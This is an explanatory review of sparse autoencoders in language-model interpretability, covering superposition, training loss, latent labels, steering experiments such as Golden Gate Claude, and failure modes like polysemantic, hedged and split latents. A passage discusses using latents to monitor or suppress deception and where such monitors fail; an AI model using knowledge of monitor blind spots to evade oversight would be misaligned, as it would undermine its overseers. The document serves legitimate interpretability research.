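# Reliability of sparse autoencoder features: what their labels mean and what changing them does

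## From a sparse autoencoder to a labelled latent to an intervention

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It splits that activity into thousands or millions of units, of which only a few are active at any moment. Each unit gets a short description, such as "mentions of coffee". Guided by these descriptions, people watch the units to find out what the model is processing, and turn them up or down to change what it writes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

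Safety researchers are interested in using SAE units both to monitor models and to change their behaviour. If a model has a unit for deception, and the unit behaves as its description suggests, an overseer could detect deception by watching the unit or reduce deception by turning it down. Turning it down also requires assuming that if a unit fires on X, changing the unit changes X and only X. Whether that assumption is sound depends on how an SAE works, where the descriptions come from and what happens when somebody alters a unit.

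### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, a few thousand of them in a small model. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Most SAEs discussed below work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Others work on the neurons inside a single layer.

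Researchers can record every neuron in a neural network at once and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic has pointed out. But many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers learn little about a text from knowing that such a neuron is active.

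The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the projection of the activation onto its direction, with negative values set to zero. If one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two projections are −0.5, which are set to zero, so all three readings are correct. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and all three readings are zero.

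Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at the same time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues explain that without high sparsity, interference between overlapping features would wipe out any gain in performance. They reason that if the features are sparse, one might recover them by looking for a set of directions from which every activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. This problem was already known in mathematics as sparse dictionary learning.

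Superposition does not seem to be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which so few neurons could be active that superposition was impossible, and the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron that fires on both. They therefore stopped trying to build models whose neurons each represent one feature, and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

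### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let **x** be the activation at one token, a vector of *n* numbers, and let the SAE have *m* units, or latents. For each latent *i* the encoder computes an activation

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned numbers and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The latent fires when **x** points far enough along **w**ᵢ to overcome the threshold that *b*ᵢ sets. The decoder has a direction **d**ᵢ for each latent and adds these directions up, each in proportion to its latent's activation:

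$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

The sum is the reconstruction, and the difference **e** = **x** − **x̂** is the reconstruction error. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise a loss, which is the average over the training tokens of

$$\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

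The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The penalty includes the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every *z*ᵢ and lengthen every **d**ᵢ to match, reducing the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

An SAE's width is its number of latents, *m*. A wider SAE has more directions available, so it can give a rare or narrow concept its own latent, but it can also split a broad concept among several. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, or 32 for each dimension of the activation. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A lower L0 usually comes with a larger reconstruction error. Raising λ in the loss above lowers L0. Some other designs set the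 number of active latents directly, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest latent activations.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model of early 2024. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore left in the error term **e**, which no latent captures. In the widest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The team wrote that they had no principled way to trade error against sparsity, and that even together the two are only a proxy for interpretability.

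The loss does not refer to human concepts or to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues noted that because an SAE is trained only on activations, its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the model's computation. They treated this as an advantage for testing, because training does not build in sensible effects on the output, so finding one is evidence that the latent does play a part.

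### Latent, feature, concept

Much of the literature uses "feature" for the SAE's unit, for whatever the model represents, and sometimes for the human idea as well, though these can differ. A latent is the SAE's unit, with an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. A feature is a property that the language model represents. A concept is a human notion, and a label is the short description that links a latent to a concept.

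*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) studied public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One example from the paper is latent 9463 at layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The latent is a row of encoder weights and a decoder direction, and the concept is coffee. The feature is whatever Llama represents at that point, which could be broader than coffee, narrower, or something English has no word for.

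When the true features are known, we can measure how closely an SAE's latents match them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and tested four SAE designs whose width and L0 matched these numbers. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the designs found directions close to only 7–9% of the true features. The best design, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. A language model's activations may not resemble these artificial ones, so the percentages do not carry over. But the experiment shows that good reconstruction does not prove that a latent's direction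 is one of the model's own.

Ronge and colleagues cite a review by Bereska and Gavves, who see no principled reason why a model's features should be interpretable to humans at all. Researchers have to check case by case whether a given latent matches a concept.

### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

The method became widely known through two Anthropic studies. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, at widths from 512 to 131,072, and examined a few latents closely. One responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at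 predicting Arabic characters. The team also fixed it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and they report an effect consistent with the Arabic interpretation. They acknowledged that they had chosen their examples for ease of analysis.

Templeton and colleagues then found that the method also worked on a large commercial model. Their best-known latent fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the team held this latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude said that it was the bridge. The team also changed a latent for errors in code. When they turned it up, the model continued correct code with an invented error message. When they turned it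 far down, the model continued faulty code with the output that a correct version would have produced.

Anthropic also let the public try a version of Claude with the bridge latent turned up. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Simon Willison reports asking it to suggest names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that the pelican had a striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables.

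Changing a model's behaviour in this way is called steering, and the demonstration did more to publicise it than any statistic. An early commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that most of the text on which the latent fires is unrelated to the bridge, so a name based on the strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had reported that weaker activations tend to occur on text about other landmarks and similar bridges. They argued that the strongest activations are the most important to get right because they influence the model most. This is a fair reply for steering at high strength, but it is less helpful for a detector that triggers whenever the latent is above zero.

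### Ablating, clamping and adding

By definition, **x** is the sum of the decoder bias, the latents' contributions and the error **e**. Changing one latent's value and leaving every other term alone therefore moves **x** along a single line, the latent's decoder direction. The three common interventions differ in how far they move it:

$$\text{ablation:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - z_i\mathbf{d}_i$$

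$$\text{clamping to } c:\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - z_i)\mathbf{d}_i$$

$$\text{adding a direction:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}_i$$

Ablation is clamping with *c* = 0. If a latent's activation is 2 on one token and 0 on the next, ablation shifts the first by −2 and leaves the second unchanged. Clamping to 10 shifts them by 8 and 10, so the latent contributes the same amount on both tokens. Adding with α = 10 shifts both by 10, regardless of their original values. Ablation only has an effect on tokens where the encoder has activated the latent. Adding doesn't use the encoder, so it would work just as well with a direction that didn't come from an SAE.

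Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent at every token and added the error term back unchanged. Restoring the error term matters because passing **x̂** to the later layers in place of **x** would discard everything the SAE had failed to capture, and any change in the output could come from that loss. They express the clamped value *c* as a multiple of the latent's maximum over the SAE's training data, and *c* can be negative even though the encoder never produces a negative value.

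Papers use the word "clamping" differently. Ronge and colleagues use it to mean multiplying the latent's own output by a coefficient *s* and adding the result to the original. Read literally, that turns *z*ᵢ into (1 + *s*)*z*ᵢ, which has no effect where the latent is at zero and ablates it when *s* is −1. A strength of 10 in their paper is a different intervention from the same strength in Anthropic's.

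These formulas guarantee that an intervention changes one latent's contribution, but not that it changes exactly one concept, because they don't hold the rest of the model fixed. The later layers process the whole altered vector without using the SAE's decomposition. Within the SAE, a shift of size *s* along **d**ᵢ also changes the input to latent *j*'s encoder by *s*(**w**ⱼ · **d**ᵢ), so a second pass through the encoder could find other latents switched on or off.

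### The six premises

A label usually comes from another language model, which describes the texts on which the latent fires. As Ronge and colleagues stress, the label is therefore independent of the latent's influence on behaviour. It describes what the encoder responds to, while an intervention acts through the decoder direction. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. For a practical user, these two conditions involve six premises.

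1. The latent responds to one thing. If it also fires on something unrelated, an alarm based on it will go off for the wrong reason, and altering it may disturb the second thing along with the first.

2. The latent is the concept's unit, and not one fragment among many. Templeton and colleagues suspected that their code-error latent had many companions for other kinds of error.

3. The latent fires whenever the concept is present. The Arabic latent was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" in the samples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, and a different latent fired there. Templeton and colleagues found this property hard to measure at scale and fell back on basic checks such as the Wikipedia sentences.

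4. The label correctly describes what the latent responds to. A latent can be perfectly consistent and still have a description that is too broad, too narrow or simply wrong.

5. What makes the latent fire is also what it does to the output. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a latent was and how much its ablation changed the result.

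6. The effect holds at the strength, in the contexts and beside the other latents with which people use it. In the Claude experiments, interesting effects typically required values outside the range seen in the SAE's training data, and values around a hundred times the maximum reduced the output to nonsense.

A monitor and an intervention lean on different parts of this list, and interventions differ among themselves.

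| Premise | Monitor | Suppression by ablation | Amplification by clamping or adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One thing | Needed, to avoid false alarms | Needed for "only X" | Needed for "only X" |
| 2. The concept's unit | Needed, unless the monitor covers all the fragments | Needed, or the other fragments keep the concept going | Often dispensable |
| 3. Fires whenever present | Needed, to avoid misses | Needed, as there is nothing to subtract at zero | Not needed |
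| 4. Correct label | Needed | Needed to choose the latent | Needed to choose the latent |
| 5. Effect matches activation | Not needed to detect a topic | Needed | Needed |
| 6. Effect holds in use | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

Two of the entries need qualification. Someone who tries many latents and keeps whichever produces the desired output doesn't need a correct label, but then all the evidence comes from the trials. A monitor can do without the fifth premise only if it is used just to detect what the model is reading or discussing. Using it to predict what the model is about to do also requires evidence about the latent's effects. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found that latents for dangerous AI were active when users asked Claude about itself. They warned against inferring malicious goals from this, since the model might use the same latents to explain that it is trained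 to be harmless.

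## Latents that respond to more than one thing

Like neurons, latents can be polysemantic. Whether a given latent is polysemantic depends on what counts as one thing, and some that look polysemantic are not.

### What only looks polysemantic

Suppose a latent labelled "coffee" also fires on "coffin". If it responds to the letters "coff" wherever they occur, it has one meaning and needs a better label. Relabelling can't fix a polysemantic latent, because any accurate label would be a list of unrelated items.

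A latent for a broad concept also fires on texts that have little in common on the surface. Ronge and colleagues found one in Llama 3.1 8B labelled as expressions of regret, mourning and sadness. It fires on "grief" and "sorrow", and more weakly on "heart" and "ache". When they turned it up, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight". Such a latent differs from a polysemantic one in that someone who knows the concept can guess whether it will fire on a new text. If a latent responds to several unrelated things, knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.

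The third case is more technical. The superposition picture gives each feature one direction, but some features may need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call it reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups **a** and **b** whose joint distribution has one of these forms:

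$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

In the first form, the two groups are independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The second form is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, one of which has **b** fixed at zero. Dog breeds might take this form, since a word names one breed or another. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift produces either form. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and both are usually needed.

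Engels and his co-authors looked for such features by grouping latents with similar decoder directions, ablating all latents outside the group and examining the remaining activations. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in circles. They also found circles for days and months in the open model Mistral 7B. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that the models use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

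SAEs represent circular features awkwardly. Reconstructing a point from two fixed axes would keep several latents active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so training tends to place many latents around the circle, each covering an arc. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. A latent pointing at Wednesday has an activation of 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and zero on the other days. This latent is one direction within a two-dimensional feature, though it looks like a latent that mixes up three days. Steering with it can also go wrong. If we add one unit of "Wednesday" to an activation that represents Sunday, the result lies close to the centre of the circle and points halfway between Monday and Tuesday. To get Wednesday, we would also have to remove Sunday.

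### Coffee, coffins and camera exposure

Ronge and colleagues provide useful hard cases. They used 32 public SAEs, one for each layer of Llama, with about 32,000 latents each and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

The coffee latent at layer 18, number 9463, behaves as its label suggests. The team wrote four sentences at each of four levels of relatedness to coffee, from vacuum energy to a creamy cappuccino, and both the peak and the average activation rose with each level. The latent also fires on German and Japanese translations of a passage about coffee. Turning it up changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down stopped the model from naming coffee as the Brazilian part of a Swedish breakfast.

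Latent 30028 at layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it fires on "coffin" as well as "coffeeshop". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unaltered model continued with "coffin", whereas with the latent at −20 it wrote "casket".

The label seems to be wrong here. The funeral stayed in the text and only the word changed, as one would expect from a latent for a spelling. The paper isn't quite consistent about what else activates the latent. According to the main text, it fires on coffee and related terms, but in an appendix it does not fire anywhere in a paragraph about espresso and coffee, where "coffee" is a single token and the fragment "coff" never occurs. The appendix fits the spelling explanation better, and so does the output at a strength of 50, which degenerates into repeated "Coffe". Automatic labelling can also identify spellings, as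 it did for a latent at layer 1 labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

The casket result alone is weak evidence. Each steering example is a single 70-token continuation. The paper shows two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", so some wording varies without any intervention, and the model might have produced the near-synonym "casket" anyway.

A latent labelled for Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals". When the prompt asked for a North African country, turning the latent up changed the model's answer from Algeria to Morocco. But after "My day starts", turning it up made the model produce "morning" several times and never "Morocco". Most of this behaviour fits one description, the letters "mor".

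Latent 14711 at layer 18 is harder to judge. Its label is "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", and it fires on exposure to loud noise, exposure to new ideas and the exposure of a photograph. Steering it at −10 removed the mention of protective glasses from advice about chemical experiments and changed a sentence about adjusting a camera's "exposure" to one about "the way a picture looks". Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the latent combines several concepts, the label is wrong or the steering failed. The latent may stand for the word "exposure", in which case it has one meaning and the label is too narrow, or for hazards, in which case it also responds to an unrelated sense from photography. One could check by testing it on texts about asbestos or radiation that never use the word. The loss of the protective glasses suggests that the latent may also represent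 danger, but that is again evidence from one continuation.

The team also describe a latent for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fires after "cup of" and "drank", even if the next word is "poison". They consider it too dependent on context to be interpretable under its current label. The label "something that somebody is drinking" would fit better and would also match the steering results, in which the favourite drink became cold water at one strength and wine at higher ones.

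Most of these latents can therefore be explained without two unrelated meanings. This gives some support to the view that SAEs find real features, since representing spellings is useful to a model that reads tokens. It is less reassuring for anyone relying on the labels. If suppressing a latent labeled "coffee" also removes the word "coffin", the user has the same problem whether the latent or the label is at fault. Ronge and colleagues add that latents for character strings undermine the original aim of finding units that match human concepts.

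### Near-duplicates and latents that are always on

The same SAEs contain many latents with almost the same label. Over 150 latents across the 32 layers have labels that mention coffee, and five of these are at layer 18. For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label and compared how strongly all five latents responded. The latent with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms. For the terms about coffee's cultural significance, the general coffee latent responded nearly four times as strongly as the latent with the matching label.

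Some of the terms were odd, such as "caffeine capitalism" and "bitter comfort", so this isn't a precise test. But it suggests that fine distinctions between labels don't help a user choose a latent. Three latents at different layers, including the "coff" latent, share the label "references to coffee" but differ in what activates them and in how they affect the output.

Other latents are active far more often than their labels suggest. A latent at layer 15 labelled for climate change is active on almost 97% of all tokens, and one at layer 7 labelled for financial and regulatory terms is active nearly as often. An alarm set to go off whenever the climate latent was above zero would go off almost constantly. The label might still describe the texts that activate the latent most strongly, but a user would then need to know what threshold to set.

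Another group of latents activates very strongly on the marker that opens every text. The paper reports that activations on this marker can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words, and a latent for monetary values reaches 156 there. Steering with these latents often still matched their labels, though the output was somewhat more erratic. Setting steering strength as a multiple of a latent's maximum activation, as Templeton and colleagues did, could cause problems with these latents because the maximum would come from a token with no content.

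None of this shows how common such latents are. Ronge and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to be exhaustive "or even properly representative", and they offer their examples as a caution against generalising from the successes. They argue that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern if a method is meant for safety-critical use. That seems a good reason not to trust a label unchecked.

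### Weak activations

A latent's meaning can be clear when it fires strongly but muddled when it fires weakly, as with the Arabic latent. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this was common, writing that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations" (quoted by Ronge and colleagues). A monitor with a threshold well above zero avoids many false alarms but also misses genuine cases where the latent fires weakly.

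Weak activations matter more when ablating a latent than when amplifying it, because ablation removes a little of the decoder direction at every token where the latent is weakly active, including tokens unrelated to the label.

### Hedging: mixing features that occur together

Some impurity comes from the way SAEs are trained. Take two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and an SAE with only one latent to spare for them. The latent fires at 1 whenever A is present. B accompanies A 20% of the time and never occurs alone. Let the decoder direction be A + βB. When A occurs alone, the squared reconstruction error is β², and when both occur it is (1 − β)², so the average error over A's appearances is

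$$0.8\,\beta^2 + 0.2\,(1-\beta)^2$$

The error is smallest at β = 0.2, where it equals 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a pure A direction. Training minimises the error, so it settles on A + 0.2B. Someone who adds ten units of this latent to get more A also adds two units of B at every token. Ablation also affects B. Where A was present without B, removing the latent's contribution leaves −0.2B.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and first studied it in artificial data. When they trained a one-latent SAE on features related in this way, B entered the latent about a quarter as strongly as A. The ratio is slightly above 0.2 because the encoder also mixes the features, so the latent activates more strongly when B is present. If we account for this but ignore biases and the sparsity penalty, the best ratio is about 0.24.

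The result depends on how the features are related. If A and B were independent, the latent contained no B, and the decoder bias absorbed B instead. If B was less likely with A than without it, the latent acquired a negative amount of B. If B could occur alone but was more common with A, a weak sparsity penalty allowed mixing and a strong one prevented it, because a latent containing some B also fires weakly on B alone, which increases the penalty. This weak firing may be one source of muddled weak activations. A stronger penalty made no difference when B occurred only with A, or when the mixture was negative, because mixing then doesn't make the latent fire more often.

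When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it separated features that were merely correlated. If feature B occurs only with feature A, adding a second latent removes the hedging but can cause absorption, in which A's latent doesn't activate on some inputs that contain A.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the team used an indirect test. They added 64 latents to each of several trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and continued training, both with the new latents and on a copy without them. If an old latent had been representing part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. The excess was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell sharply as the number of latents grew, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536.

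Random directions are a fairly lenient comparison, since activations vary more in some directions than in others and a decoder might drift along the high-variance directions for other reasons. An individual case makes the measurement more convincing. In one SAE, the added latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. The "rel" latent had apparently represented part of "stylesheet" before the new latent was added.

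Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs with at most 65,536 latents, on models with at most 2 billion parameters. They still expect hedging to be normal, because very wide SAEs also miss features and almost every feature in language correlates with some others. They also found more hedging in matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption by making small groups of latents reconstruct the activation on their own, because each small group acts as a narrow SAE. Weighting the groups differently improved most of their measures but didn't eliminate absorption or hedging.

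Hedging would add cups or breakfast to a coffee latent, because they often occur with coffee, but not coffins, which rarely do. A person reading the examples that activate the latent most strongly would probably accept cups or breakfast as part of its meaning, so hedging is harder to spot than an unrelated homonym. Negative mixing is even harder to spot, because it only makes the latent fire less.

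### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove this for a small case in *Sparse but Wrong*. Suppose one feature occurs alone 40% of the time, it occurs together with a second feature 40% of the time, and neither occurs 20% of the time. The SAE has two latents but may use only one at a time. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE loses a whole feature whenever both occur, and the average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two features, it reconstructs the pair perfectly and makes an error of 0.5 when the first feature is alone, which halves the average error to 0.2.

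Their experiments show the same thing happening in training. In artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of the latents came to include some of the fifth feature, with a positive sign if the features tended to occur together and a negative one if they tended not to. A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it recovered all the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, yet the trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88). At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed, but many were still correct.

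Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but here that standard would lead them to reject the correct SAE and keep the corrupted one. Correcting L0 late in training is not enough either. SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, while those whose L0 came down from 20 recovered the features.

For a real model there is no true L0 to look up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a substitute: the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents,

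$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\rvert$$

If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions overlap more and this number rises. In the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, each using only a few latents, peaked at around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and the two researchers conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

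The evidence rules out very low L0 values more convincingly than it identifies the right one, as they acknowledge. One of the Gemma curves is nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so a single correct value may not exist. The classification peak is also weaker support than it looks, because latents that training has barely shaped can still classify well. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some of their parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.69 on tasks of this kind, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

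Even the right L0 doesn't guarantee clean latents. In the earlier artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, L0 and width both matched the true values, yet three of the four designs missed nearly all the features. They point out that previous artificial tests used few features per dimension, which makes recovery easier. The test above with 50 features used 100 dimensions, although a version with 40 dimensions gave a roughly similar minimum. The design also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and expected their results to hold for TopK, which limits it for each input separately. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, however, TopK recovered far more features than BatchTopK.

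Steering with a mixed latent can cause worse problems than adding an unwanted topic. If the latent contains a little of every feature that tends to occur with its main one, turning it up can produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. If it contains negative amounts of other features, turning it up moves the model's activations in directions that may not represent anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of SAE steering. A direct test would be to steer one model towards the same concepts with SAEs that differ only in L0 and check whether the side effects shrink as the latents become purer.

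## Concepts divided among several latents

A latent can respond to only one thing and still represent only part of a concept. The usual cause is splitting, in which a larger SAE uses several latents for a concept that a smaller SAE represents with one. Bricken and colleagues found that a smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters, while a larger SAE had three. One of the three fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded ASCII text.

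### Why a wider SAE splits concepts

Suppose a model represents algebra as **p** + **a** and geometry as **p** + **g**, where **p** is the part they share as mathematics and **a** and **g** are the parts specific to each subject. Let **p** have length 1, **a** and **g** have length 0.5, and all three be perpendicular to one another. If the two subjects are equally common and the SAE has one latent for both, the best direction for that latent is halfway between the two representations, which leaves a squared error of 0.125 on every token about either subject. If the SAE has a second latent, each subject can have its own, which reduces the error to zero with still only one active latent per token.

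A human reader might prefer a general latent for **p** and one specific latent each for **a** and **g**. This arrangement also reconstructs everything perfectly, but it needs two active latents per token. The sparsity penalty described earlier is then 1.5λ per token, compared with about 1.12λ for separate algebra and geometry latents. Training therefore favours dropping the general latent and including a copy of **p** in each specific one.

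The same pressure toward sparsity can join unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a coloured shape, while an SAE with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one. The wider SAE is sparser, but it has no latent for blue. To suppress blue, a user would have to find and ablate the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, which would also remove information about shape.

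### Upper-case and lower-case L

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting on a concept with a known correct answer, the first letter of a token. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs, at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, has two latents that match "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on those that start with an upper-case "L".

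They tested for splitting with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. A *k*-sparse probe uses only *k* latents. To choose them, the team trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept the *k* latents with the largest weights. They then trained an ordinary probe on those *k* and recorded its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases the probe identifies). They counted a split if allowing one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

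For example, suppose 80% of the tokens starting with L are lower-case. A latent that fires on exactly those tokens has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. Adding a latent that fires on exactly the upper-case ones raises F1 to 1. In the actual SAE, adding a second latent raised F1 markedly for L but left it roughly constant for N. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0, as expected if the sparsity penalty causes them.

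The team chose the 0.03 threshold by inspecting cases like L, where F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1. At this threshold, the test misses small fragments. For example, if the first latent raises no false alarms and misses 5% of the cases, adding a second latent that catches all the missed cases raises F1 by less than 0.03. The score can also rise because the extra latent helps the probe rule out false alarms, in which case that latent isn't a fragment of the concept. And since the test needs labelled examples, it can't detect splits in a concept that nobody thought to check.

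### Boundaries that make sense and boundaries that don't

Splitting a "starts with L" latent into an upper-case and a lower-case latent does little harm. Chanin and colleagues point out that both latents are easy to identify, and that whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the task. Anyone who reads the label "lower-case l" can guess that there may be an upper-case latent.

Other splits follow no recognisable pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls these incoherent and gives an example from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Latent 13143 fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and apparently on every other word beginning with "sta" except "state", which activates latent 13256 instead. Each latent's label fitted the texts on which it fired. Studying latent 13143 alone could not have revealed the gap, because the examples that activate a latent never include the cases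 it skips. A researcher testing the tool noticed it when reading the two latents' examples side by side. The gap may also be a case of absorption, if the "state" latent's decoder direction includes the general "sta" concept.

Incoherent splits seem to be rare, at least in this SAE. Three interpretability researchers sorted all 16,384 of its latents using DECODE, a tool for inspecting latents and their labels. Each researcher judged some latents by hand and used a classifier to extend those judgements to the rest. Their results put 57, 18 and 42 latents in incoherent splits, or at most 0.35% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because each researcher's results included only 23–44% of the incoherent splits in a reference set that one of the tool's developers labelled with help from a language model. The tool also skipped pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity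 below a threshold, by default 0.40. Even if the true number were several times higher than these counts, most latents would be unaffected.

### Moving latents between SAEs of different widths

If narrow SAEs merge concepts and wide ones split them, some width in between might do neither. Leask and colleagues tested the underlying idea that SAEs can find canonical units, which they define as unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

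Their first method, called stitching, moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. They applied it to eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two for Gemma-2-2B. In one experiment, they added latents one at a time from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one. Latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent already there, which the team calls novel latents, tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. More similar latents tended to increase the error because the SAE then represented the same thing twice, so the team had to remove a latent's counterparts when inserting it.

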